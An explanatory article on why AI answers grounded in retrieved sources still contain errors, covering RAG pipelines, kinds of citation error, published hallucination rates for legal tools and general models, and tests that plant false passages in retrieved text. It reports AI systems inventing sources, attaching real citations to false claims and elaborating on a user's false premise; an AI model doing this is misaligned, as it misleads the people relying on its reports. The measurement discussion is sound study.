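# Why AI answers grounded in retrieved sources still contain errors, and what that means for human review

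## What is a retrieval-grounded answer, and what counts as an error in it?

A retrieval-grounded answer is one that an AI system writes from documents it has just looked up, usually citing them. Search assistants produce such answers from the open web, legal publishers sell research tools that produce them from case law, and many companies run an assistant over their own manuals and policies. These grounded systems are all built around a language model, a program that learned the statistical patterns of a very large body of text and writes new text one fragment at a time. A language model can also answer without documents, from what it retained of its training text, but it then writes wrong dates as fluently as right ones.

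*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a test of commercial legal research tools, describes the difference between answering from memory and answering from retrieved sources as closed-book versus open-book. A model with no sources answers from memory when asked what year the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*. That may be good enough for a famous case, but for an obscure one the model can produce a year that only looks plausible. A grounded system first finds the case in a legal database, then gives the model the record along with the question. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a name that comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which joined a search component over Wikipedia to a text generator.

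### From question to cited answer

In an invented example, a support employee at a company that sells water heaters asks the company's AI assistant whether the warranty covers the repair of a heater that failed after 20 months, and what to tell the customer.

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the company's documents into short passages. (Lewis and colleagues, for example, cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words.) An embedding model then turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and the software stores the lists in an index.

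The system also turns the question into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists in the index. The 2020 design multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and ranks the passages by the sum. Other systems search by keyword or send the query to a web search engine, and many filter the results afterwards. Only the top few passages are used to write the answer; Lewis and colleagues trained their system with five or ten. A passage ranked below those has no effect on the answer, even if a person would have considered it highly relevant.

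The software then puts the chosen passages and the question into the prompt, which is the text the model works from to write its answer. Each fragment of the answer depends on both the passages and what the model retained from training, so the model is not simply copying. When Lewis and colleagues tested their system on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, it gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained it.

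OpenAI tells developers that the citations in an answer show only the most relevant references, and that a separate field lists every page the model consulted, which is often a longer list. Readers can use a citation to check a sentence, but it doesn't prove that the sentence came from the cited source.

In this pipeline the system retrieves once and then writes. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of newer designs, describes a loop instead, called agentic RAG. The system keeps a working memory that at first holds only the user's question. At each turn the model outputs an action: a search query, a reasoning step, a call to another tool, or a signal to stop. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the memory, and the model bases its next action on everything in the memory. After the stop signal, or at a fixed limit of turns, the model writes the answer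 from the memory. So if a first search brings up warranty terms that refer to a separate list of exclusions, the model can search for that list, which a system that retrieves once cannot do.

Both forms are in commercial use. OpenAI distinguishes a quick web search, in which the model passes on what the top results contain, from agentic search, in which a reasoning model analyses the results and may search again. The agentic model can also open a page and search within it. According to Google's *Introducing AI Mode in Australia*, AI Mode in Google Search breaks a question into subtopics and issues many queries for it. The text behind an answer may therefore be far longer than the few cited pages a reviewer sees.

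### Faithful claims and true claims

A claim is faithful if the retrieved text supports it, whether or not that text is true. Answers are grounded in sources because faithful claims are usually true, but a claim can be faithful to a source that is wrong, or true without any support in the retrieved text.

A faithful claim can be false because its source is out of date. Lexis+ AI, the research assistant of the legal publisher LexisNexis, gave Magesh and colleagues an answer about abortion law based on the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. It cited a real decision that describes *Casey* and that no court had overturned. But the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022, and the correct standard was rational basis review.

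A true claim can also lack support. Magesh and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an answer that says the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage and cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which concerns the warnings police must give suspects. The statement is correct, but the case that supports it is *Obergefell v. Hodges*, so a lawyer who copied the answer into a brief would cite the wrong case.

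The same problem turned up earlier in research on automatic summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) discuss a BBC article about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London. The article never gave the year of the election, but a model's summary and the journalist's own summary both correctly added "2016". Maynez and colleagues call such an addition a factual hallucination. They report no consensus on whether to tolerate it, but would accept it themselves when it improves the summary. Over 90% of the additions from outside the document in their data were wrong, however, which gives some reason for caution.

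Researchers still disagree about what counts as an error. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) judge a claim by the retrieved text alone in *RT4CHART*, a method for detecting hallucinations, so a true statement fails if the text does not support it. They reason that details such as whether a subscription plan includes email support vary between plans and change over time, so the company's documents are a better authority than what a model learned in training. This rule also lets an auditor check every claim using only the documents. However, an answer that faithfully repeats overruled law from those documents would pass. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) also separate retrieval failures from hallucination in *HalluHard*, a test built on multi-turn conversations, arguing that retrieval failures reflect a different ability. Magesh and colleagues grade the whole product, so they count an answer as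 a failure if the search step retrieves law from the wrong jurisdiction and the model cites it.

The wider standard is better for someone who has to act on the answer, because a customer or a judge will not care which component was at fault. From here on, "hallucination" therefore means a claim stated as fact that is false or that its cited source does not support.

### Kinds of error

In a reference error, the cited source does not exist or the citation misidentifies it. A notorious example is the invented court cases that some US lawyers cited in filings after using ChatGPT. In a content error, the source exists but does not contain what the answer attributes to it. Fan and colleagues give the example of a sentence citing the paper on SimpleQA, a published set of test questions, for the claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists and is cited correctly, but SimpleQA's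 designers required answers that do not change over time.

Content errors take more work to find than reference errors. Searching for the title exposes most reference errors, but checking for a content error means opening the source, understanding it, judging its authority and comparing it with the claim. The distinction between the two also matters when reading advertising claims. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which Magesh and colleagues accept only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. When they asked the company's tool about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it gave them a real case that another judge had decided.

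A source may be real and support the claim but still be the wrong one to rely on. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source exists and supports the claim from whether it is adequate for what the reader intends to do. For example, a trial in adults can support a sentence about dosage but provide no basis for treating a child.

An omission is information the reader needed but the answer left out. Counts of false or unsupported statements cover only what the answer says, so they miss omissions. Magesh and colleagues, for instance, grade a partly complete answer as correct as long as nothing in it is false.

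An abstention is a refusal to answer, or a statement that the sources do not settle the question. It is the right result when the system lacks sufficient context, meaning enough retrieved information to answer the question correctly. When the retrieved text does contain the answer, an abstention is a failure, but a fairly minor one, because the reader knows the question is still open. Magesh and colleagues class refusals as incomplete answers and do not count them as hallucinations.

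A material error is one that could change what the reader decides or does, so whether an error is material depends on the reader as well as the text. A wrong tank size matters little to a support agent dealing with a warranty, but a great deal to a plumber ordering a replacement.

### One answer, five claims

Suppose the heater company's assistant answers the question about the failed heater in five sentences, each with a citation, and a careful colleague checks them all.

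| Claim in the answer | Cited source | What the check finds | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warranty runs for 24 months from purchase. | Warranty Terms 2026 | The terms contain this rule, and it is current. | Sound |
| The customer must have registered the heater. | Warranty Terms 2026 | Under the terms, registration is optional. | Content error; false; material |
| Collection of the heater is free. | Service Guide 2023 | The guide does promise free collection, but the company introduced a fee in 2025. | Faithful but false; material |
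| The tank holds 50 litres. | Warranty Terms 2026 | True, but the size appears neither in the terms nor in any other retrieved passage. | Content error; true; not material |
| Repairs take about ten working days. | Service Bulletin 48 | Ten days is about right, but there is no Bulletin 48. | Reference error; true; not material |

The colleague also notices that the answer doesn't mention the warranty's exclusion for limescale damage. In a hard-water area, that exclusion could determine whether the warranty applies.

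The error rate of this answer depends on what counts as an error. Of its five claims, one has a source that does not exist (20%). Two are false, and the same two are material errors (40%). Three are not supported by the source given for them (60%), and four are hallucinations in the wide sense (80%). None of these figures includes the omission, because an omission leaves no sentence to count. If we count whole answers instead of claims, the error rate is 100% on any of these tests.

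Published studies differ in this way. Fan and colleagues divide the number of hallucinated claims by the number of claims they could extract and verify. They extract only claims that carry a reference, so uncited falsehoods are not counted. For programming questions, where citations are rare, they judge the response as a whole. Magesh and colleagues grade whole answers and mark an answer incorrect if it contains any inaccurate statement. Yu and colleagues label each claim as entailed, contradicted or baseless, and flag the entire answer if any claim is contradicted or baseless.

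What counts as an error also depends on how finely the answer is divided into claims. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) quotes a sentence from a news summary: "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supports the prison term but not the arrest date. The sentence is therefore unsupported if it is checked as a single claim, but if it is split into two claims, one of them is supported.

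The percentage of claims that are wrong doesn't determine the percentage of answers that contain an error, because that also depends on how the wrong claims are distributed. Suppose 100 answers contain five claims each, and ten of the 500 claims (2%) are wrong. If the ten are in ten different answers, 10% of the answers contain an error. If they make up all the claims in two answers, only 2% do. A "2% error rate" reported without saying what it counts could describe either case, or a system in which 2% of answers contain an error and a far lower percentage of claims are wrong.

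### The argument for human review

The case for having people check grounded answers comes down to four steps:

1. Grounding lowers the error rate but leaves it above zero.
2. Volume turns that rate into a steady count of errors.
3. Some of the errors escape checking.
4. Therefore people must verify the answers.

Mulakkayala and colleagues start from the premise that grounding reduces unsupported statements without eliminating them, and add that a reader cannot tell a grounded sentence from an invented one. The error that remains after grounding is called residual error. If an organisation received 10,000 grounded answers a month and 2% were materially wrong, it would receive 200 materially wrong answers a month. A reviewer or an automatic detector would find some of them. The catch rate is the share of real errors that a check finds, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers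 or claims that it wrongly flags. Undetected error is error that gets past every check before somebody uses the answer.

The conclusion follows less neatly from the list than it appears to. Human reviewers also miss errors, so adding them should reduce the number of undetected errors but may not eliminate them. The last step also leaves open which answers a person should check, and how thoroughly. Human verification could mean anything from comparing every claim with its source, which at five claims per answer would take the organisation 50,000 comparisons a month, to opening one answer in a hundred and clicking on its links.

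## How often are grounded answers still wrong, and why do published rates differ so much?

Published error rates for grounded systems run from about 1% to more than 50%. The systems differ in quality, but a good part of that range comes from differences between the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 reportedly gets 1.4% of its summaries wrong on one set of documents and 15.1% on another, even though a single company runs both tests. Anyone using a published rate to plan their own checking needs to know what tasks the test used, how it counted errors and who graded the answers.

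### Commercial legal tools

Magesh and colleagues ran the most careful test of products that people pay for. They preregistered it, which means they recorded their plan before running the tools, so they could not drop awkward questions afterwards without anyone noticing. They wrote more than 200 legal queries and put them to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI), and GPT-4, a general-purpose model with no legal database. They then read the answers themselves and classified them as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated. Incomplete answers include refusals, accurate replies to a different question, and correct statements with no citation.

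| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | about 18% | about 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | about 25% | about 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | under 23% | over 60% | about 17% | over 40% |

(The article's summary gives the 65%, the 42%, the "over 60%" and the range of 17% to 33%, and puts Westlaw at nearly twice the hallucination rate of the other two. The remaining entries are arithmetic from those.)

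All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, so grounding helped, but much less than advertised. In February 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in the Westlaw product, but the product then got about a third of the queries wrong.

The ranking changes in the last column, which covers only full answers. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have about the same overall hallucination rate, but Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to most queries, and more than two in five of its full answers were wrong, compared with about one in five for Lexis+ AI. The last column is therefore more useful to a lawyer deciding whether to trust a full answer.

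The two Thomson Reuters products also differ greatly, so neither product's figure can be used as "the Thomson Reuters error rate". An early version of the study set off a dispute over which product the researchers had tested, and the published article covers both.

Some of the errors would be hard for a reader to notice. Westlaw's tool described a nonexistent paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that supposedly makes certain deadlines jurisdictional, meaning that a court has no power to hear a case filed late. A Supreme Court decision on a related provision suggests that the deadlines are not jurisdictional. When another user wrongly assumed that Justice Ginsburg had not joined the Supreme Court's decision legalising same-sex marriage, Ask Practical Law AI did not correct the mistake and added false details.

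The error rate in everyday legal work could well be lower, because Magesh and colleagues designed their queries partly to expose weaknesses, and lawyers presumably face fewer trick questions. With about 200 queries, chance alone could also move a rate of 17% by five percentage points either way. That is too little to explain the gap between 17% and 33%, but enough that small differences between products shouldn't decide a purchase. These rates describe the tools as they stood in 2024.

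### Newer models on harder questions

HalluHard, a more recent test by Fan and colleagues, takes 200 of its 250 legal questions from the set that Magesh and colleagues built. It tests general-purpose models from late 2025, with and without web search, so it shows how those models handle similar questions but can't replace a new test of the legal products.

The full set has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Fan and colleagues drew the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of those papers had more than 1,000 citations, and half had between 5 and 30. The medical questions come from published guidelines, such as those of the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. Domain experts reviewed all the questions.

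Each conversation had three turns: the tested model answered an opening question, then two natural follow-ups, each written by a second model that had read the conversation so far. Every question included an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three non-programming fields and checked five claims per answer, for a maximum of 1,500 per field. An automated judge, a language model with search, looked up each cited source, read the full text where it could, including PDFs, and decided whether the source existed and whether it supported the claim.

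The table gives the percentage of claims that failed, or for programming the percentage of whole responses.

| Field | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research questions | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
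| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved the average error rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by a little under a third for OpenAI's GPT-5.2-thinking. The lowest error rate in the test was still 30%.

The rate rose with search for GPT-5.2-thinking on law and Claude Opus 4.5 on programming, but chance could explain both increases. The legal rate rose by 2.1 percentage points, and with nearly 1,500 claims behind each figure, chance could produce a difference of about 3.5 points. The programming rate rose by 3.3 points, which is also within the range of chance with 600 responses behind each figure. The amount of reasoning the model did before answering made a larger difference. When Fan and colleagues varied it for GPT-5.2 on the legal questions without search, the rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. The legal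 results for GPT-5.2-thinking therefore give no evidence that search helped and little evidence that it did harm.

The large gains on research and medicine also need a caveat. A model without search still had to cite sources, so it had to recall both a real publication and its contents. A true claim could fail because the model had attached the wrong paper to it. Someone who uses a model without search and never asks for citations would not run into that kind of failure. The drop from 84.0% to 29.6% therefore measures how much search improves cited claims, and it very likely overstates how much search improves the truth of answers.

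Search also changed which errors were left. On the research questions, Fan and colleagues report reference errors and content errors separately:

| Model | Reference errors | Content errors | Claims with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% |

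The first two columns overlap almost completely, because a source that doesn't exist can't support a claim. Subtracting the reference errors from the total leaves the claims whose sources are real and correctly identified but don't support them. Search cut these from 45.4% of claims to 22.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.2-thinking, they barely changed, going from 47.2% to 46.2%, so nearly all of the improvement in its score came from no longer citing nonexistent papers or getting papers' details wrong.

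With search on, about three quarters of Claude Opus 4.5's failed claims and almost nine in ten of GPT-5.2-thinking's cited a genuine source, so a reviewer who only checks that the links lead to real sources would miss most of the errors. The difference between the two models may come partly from the types of sources they used. Claude cited more encyclopedic pages and GPT more research papers. Many papers exist mainly as PDFs, which the judge could open but the models could not open from the search results. Some of the measured error therefore comes from the search tool supplied with the model, and a product that reads PDFs properly might do better with the same model.

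Only these two models have results with search. Fan and colleagues left out Google's Gemini because their judge could not open the links its search tool returned, and the open-weight models they tested (which anyone can download) had no built-in search. Larger and newer models within each family generally did better. Without search, the average error rate fell from 85.1% for the smallest GPT-5 to 71.8% for the standard one and 58.8% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so 30% may no longer be the best any system can do on such questions.

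### Where the low rates come from

Tests at the other end of the range hardly require the model to find anything. Vectara, a company that sells software for building grounded systems, has run a public leaderboard of hallucination rates since 2023. The model summarises a document it is given, so a poor search cannot affect the result. Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, compares the summaries with the documents, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* by Tamber, Bao and colleagues. The paper reports that even in this setting, models frequently add unsupported information or contradict the text they were given.

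Vectara later introduced a second, more detailed leaderboard, arguing that the measurement has to change as the models do. GPT-5's reported rate was 1.4% on the older leaderboard and 15.1% on the newer one, and the difference in tests explains the roughly tenfold gap. Vectara also has a commercial interest in the subject and built the detector that does the scoring. That doesn't make its numbers wrong, but they carry less weight than results from an independent test.

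Error rates are low on easy questions, even without any documents. Fan and colleagues say they built HalluHard because older tests had become too easy to separate good models from better ones. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-thinking with web search answers 95.1% of the questions correctly. The answer key is wrong for an estimated 3% of the questions, so errors in the key may account for half or more of the remaining failures. On LongFact, which asks for long answers on well-documented topics, models in the GPT-5 family have error rates as low as about 1% without web access.

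A model answering from memory can have an error rate of 1% on one test while a model with web search has an error rate of 30% on another. The choice of questions can affect the rate more than whether the answers are grounded, and a company that wants to advertise a low rate has many tests to choose from.

Companies' own figures can also change without any change to the product. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% in a copy saved about two hours later. The same edit lowered the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%, and OpenAI kept changing the metric afterwards. A company spokesperson said the fixes made the numbers the best estimate of how the available model performs.

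Correcting mistakes is better than leaving them in place, but the edit also changed the comparison readers were likely to care about. Astra hallucinated about a third as often as its predecessor on the first version and about a fifth as often on the second. Comparing the 2% with GPT-5.2-thinking's 38.2% on HalluHard would be even worse, because both the model and the test are different, so readers couldn't tell how much of the gap is progress.

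### What the percentages count

| Test | Task | What the rate counts | What fails | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | Answer legal queries, some built to expose weaknesses | Whole answers | Any false statement, or a false claim of support | People |
| Fan and colleagues | Hold a three-turn conversation with citations | Cited claims; whole responses for programming | A source that doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim | A language model with search |
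| Vectara | Summarise a supplied document | Summaries | Content that the document doesn't support | A detection model |

The similar rates in the first two rows measure different things. Westlaw's tool hallucinated in about 33% of its answers to legal queries in 2024, while Claude Opus 4.5 with search hallucinated in 33.0% of its claims on the legal part of HalluHard. If the wrong claims are spread fairly evenly, most of Claude's answers contain at least one, so the share of its answers with an error is probably well above 33%. This doesn't show that Claude is worse than Westlaw's tool, because Claude's figure includes follow-up questions and comes from an automated judge.

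HalluHard's published average mixes two units, because it counts claims in three fields and responses in the fourth, programming. Across the three claim-based fields alone, search lowers Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from 71.5% to 30.6%, and GPT-5.2-thinking's from 60.9% to 45.7%. The headline comparison still holds, but search appears to help Claude considerably more than it does in the published average.

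The error rate per claim can also fall while the reader gets more errors. In the legal questions, GPT-5.2 cited 647 different references with no reasoning and 920 at the highest reasoning setting, because it wrote longer and more detailed answers. Suppose a short answer has ten claims and 40% are wrong, while a longer one has twenty and 30% are wrong. The longer answer has a lower error rate but contains six errors instead of four. Fan and colleagues check the same number of claims from each answer, which makes the comparison between models fair but doesn't show how many errors the whole answer contains.

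The definition of an error can raise or lower the reported rate. HalluHard doesn't count uncited falsehoods, but it does count a true sentence that cites the wrong paper. Vectara's leaderboards don't penalize a summary for faithfully repeating a false statement from its source. None of these tests measures whether an error would have mattered to anyone.

That last gap is important for the organisation with 10,000 answers a month because its 2% refers to answers that are *materially* wrong. If 10% of its answers contained some hallucination and one in five of those could change a decision, 2% of its answers would be materially wrong. If half of them could, it would be 5%. Converting any published rate into a rate of material errors requires an estimate of that share, which has to come from people who know what the answers are for.

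### Who gets credit for not answering

A system's measured error rate depends on how the test counts questions it declines to answer. Suppose a system gets 100 questions, 80 easy and 20 hard, and its answers are wrong on 5% of the easy ones and half of the hard ones. If it answers everything, it makes 14 errors. If it declines all the hard questions, it makes four, which is 4% of all the questions or 5% of those it answered. If refusals count as failures, its error rate is 24%, which makes it look worse than it would if it had answered everything and got 14% wrong.

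HalluHard calculates its error rate per claim, so an answer that says only that the sources don't settle the matter doesn't affect the rate. Magesh and colleagues count incomplete answers separately, which is the most useful method because readers can then work out the rate under other ways of counting them.

How often models abstain also depends on the question. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked about invented artworks and papers and about real but obscure ones. The models were more likely to abstain when the work was invented and more likely to make up an answer when it was obscure. They suggest that the training data contains just enough about an obscure work to prompt a guess. The models also abstained far more often on short questions than on the long, open-ended ones.

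Both findings affect how an organisation should test a system before buying it. Asking about made-up products is a popular way to check whether an assistant will decline to answer when it lacks the information, but the results may be too favourable. Questions about a real product that appears in only one old manual would probably be a harder test, and closer to what employees will ask.

### Correcting for the judge's own errors

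Checking thousands of claims by hand is expensive, so most large tests use an automated judge, which makes mistakes. Researchers can correct the measured error rate for these mistakes with a short calculation if they know how often the judge catches real errors and how often it flags correct claims.

Let *p* be the true error rate, *s* the judge's catch rate and *f* its false-alarm rate. The judge flags a share *s* of the wrong claims and a share *f* of the sound ones, so the rate it reports, *r*, is

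*r* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

Solving for the true rate gives

*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Suppose a judge catches 90% of errors, wrongly flags 5% of sound claims, and reports an error rate of 10%. The true rate is then (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 5.9%. In a batch of 1,000 claims, about 59 are wrong, and the judge catches 53 of them. It also flags 47 of the 941 sound claims, so nearly half of the 100 flags behind the reported 10% are false alarms.

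Epidemiologists make the same correction for the same reason when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. When the disease is rare, most people tested are healthy, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many false positives.

With this judge, the size and direction of the distortion depend on the true rate:

| True error rate | Rate the judge reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
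| 2% | 6.7% |
| 5.9% | 10.0% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 60% | 56.0% |

The judge overstates a system's error rate when the true rate is below a third and understates it when the true rate is above a third. It also shrinks the measured difference between any two systems to 85% of its real size, because its catch rate minus its false-alarm rate is 0.85. If HalluHard's judge had these error rates, Claude Opus 4.5's improvement with search would be about 35 percentage points instead of the reported 30.

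The corrected rate depends heavily on the judge's estimated catch rate and false-alarm rate. With the same reported 10% and a catch rate of 90%, the true rate would be 9.1% if the false-alarm rate were 2% instead of 5%, and 2.4% if it were 8%. A few points of uncertainty about the judge can therefore change the answer almost fourfold. If the formula gives a negative number, the assumed false-alarm rate is too high for that set of claims, or the sample was unlucky. The method also assumes that the judge grades every system equally well, which may not be true. For example, a judge that reads at most a few pages of a source will wrongly fail more claims from a system that cites long documents.

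Published tests seldom give the two rates separately. Fan and colleagues, for example, report how often their judge agreed with two postgraduate students, who labelled just over 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The judge matched the students' agreed verdict 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was right and 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on the second question, so part of the disagreement may come from claims on which careful people differ. SAFE, an older and widely used automated method that uses only the snippets a search engine returns, matched the students 81.8% of the time.

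The judge disagreed with the students on 12.1% of claims. We don't know whether it was too strict or too lenient, but we can estimate limits for the true error rate. If all of those disagreements were false alarms, Claude Opus 4.5's content error rate of 29.5% on research questions would really be 17.4%. If they were all missed errors, it would be 41.6%. The true rate is presumably somewhere in between. These limits are approximate, because they come from ten answers and assume that the judge does as well on everything else. Even 17.4% is far above the 1% or 2% at the bottom of the published range.

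Low rates are more sensitive to the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged 2% of sound summaries would report a rate of about 2% for a system that made no errors, so a reported 1.4% means that Vectara's detector must raise very few false alarms on the older set. We can infer much less from that figure about how many faulty summaries the detector misses. If it caught 90% of them, the true rate could be at most about 1.6%, and if it caught only half, the true rate could be as high as 2.8%.

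By the same arithmetic, if 2% of the organisation's 10,000 monthly answers are materially wrong, the judge described above will flag 6.7% of the answers, and managers may conclude that the error rate is more than three times what it is. Before relying on an automated figure, they would need people to grade a sample of the same answers, including plenty that the judge had passed, and to calculate the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate from those grades.

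## Why do errors remain when the system can look up the sources?

Grading a sample of answers shows how many are wrong but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. A better search won't help if the model misreads what the search finds, and a better model won't help much if the company's only document on the subject is out of date. The five-sentence answer about the failed water heater contained four faulty claims and an omission, and each could have come from a different step:

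| Where the error enters | What could have happened | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| The documents | Nobody at the company wrote down repair times, so the model supplied a figure and a source for it. | "About ten working days", citing a bulletin that doesn't exist |
| The search | The limescale exclusion is in a separate list, which ranked below the passages the system kept. | No mention of the exclusion |
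| The source | The 2023 guide still promises free collection. | A promise that the company withdrew in 2025 |
| The writing | Many manufacturers require registration, and the model wrote what is usual instead of what these terms contain. | A false condition with a real citation |
| The citation | The model recalled the tank size from training and cited the document at hand. | A true claim with the wrong source |

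These causes are guesses, because different causes can produce the same faulty sentence. The registration claim, for instance, might be a misreading. If the terms require registration for an optional extended warranty, the model may have merged that rule with the one for the standard warranty. Researchers can tell such causes apart only by controlling which passages the model receives.

### Passages that are on topic but don't answer the question

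A search set to return the five closest passages will do so even when none of them contains the answer. The passages will usually be on topic, because the software chose them for their similarity to the question. For example, a passage listing the parts a warranty covers closely matches a question about a heater that failed after 20 months, even if it omits the warranty's length.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, tried to separate errors caused by missing information from those caused by poor reading. They call retrieved text sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes the text sufficient. The test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a system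 can use it on live questions. However, a passage with a clear but wrong answer also passes.

The text supplied to the model was often insufficient to answer the question. Joren and colleagues labelled the text for three public sets of questions using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had been 93% accurate on 115 examples labelled by people. In Musique, whose questions require combining two to four facts, the text was insufficient for 55.4% of the questions. Even in FreshQA, which comes with hand-picked web pages that should support each answer, it was insufficient for 22.6%. Supplying more text helped a little up to about 6,000 tokens (fragments of words) and hardly at all beyond that.

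The 115 hand-labelled examples also show what models did in each situation:

| Model | Enough text: correct | Enough text: declined | Enough text: wrong | Too little: correct | Too little: declined | Too little: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |

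All three models gave some wrong answers even when the text they were given contained the necessary information. When it didn't, they declined to answer half the time or a little more. When they did answer without the information, GPT-4o was wrong about 40% of the time and the other two about 80%. The test included only 63 questions with enough text and 52 without, chosen to be hard, and all three models date from 2024. These results are better evidence that both kinds of error exist than of how often a current product makes them.

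Retrieval can make a model less likely to decline to answer. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that drop is intended, since the documents answer many of the questions. But Joren and colleagues suspect that having any text makes the models more confident, whether or not it answers the question.

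A system that refused to answer whenever a check found the text insufficient would lose many correct answers, because the models were right on 35% to 62% of such questions in the public sets. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. In others, the text supplied one part of the answer and the model's memory supplied the rest. For example, one question was about which role an actress had played in *Married... with Children*. The text identified the actresses but not their roles, so the model had to know the roles already.

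Joren and colleagues had more success when they combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of whether it was right, and withheld the answers with the worst scores. The share of correct answers among those given rose by 2% to 10%. They also tried to train a small model, Mistral 7B, to say "I don't know" more often. They used 2,000 training examples, and changed the answer to "I don't know" in 400 that lacked sufficient text. On Musique, the share of questions the model declined instead fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

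### Wrong and outdated sources

Sometimes the search returns a passage that gives a wrong answer to the question. A model that learned the right answer in training could in principle still answer correctly. Researchers test whether models do this by inserting false answers into otherwise ordinary passages.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news. The models readily accepted corrections from the passages they were given, but they also adopted many errors. When a model's own answer was right and the passage was wrong, GPT-4o followed the passage 60.8% of the time, and Claude Opus, the most resistant model, did so 31.3% of the time. Keeping a wrong answer despite a correct passage was much rarer, at 4% to 7%.

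Plausible errors in a source were more likely to end up in the answer than absurd ones. In one example, the correct maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a drug for agitation, was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg when it had no documents. When Wu and colleagues gave it a passage with the dose changed to 45 mg, it answered 45. When they changed the dose to 300 mg, it went back to 20. Outdated documents are like the passage that said 45 mg, because an old price or deadline was once correct and still looks reasonable.

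*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) found that newer models are still vulnerable to false passages. For each of 3,629 questions about news events, a model wrote a true passage, a false one and an uninformative one, all similar in style and length. About half the events took place before the tested models' training data ended, and the rest took place after. The ordinary prompt told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed correct if they conflicted. A second prompt, Verify, told it to check whether the passage was reliable, then either answer from the passage or decline. The table shows how often each model gave the planted false answer.

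| Model | Older events, ordinary prompt | Older events, Verify | Newer events, ordinary prompt | Newer events, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 80.5% | 94.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 93.4% | 89.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 88.8% | 76.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | not tested | 71.6% | 60.9% |

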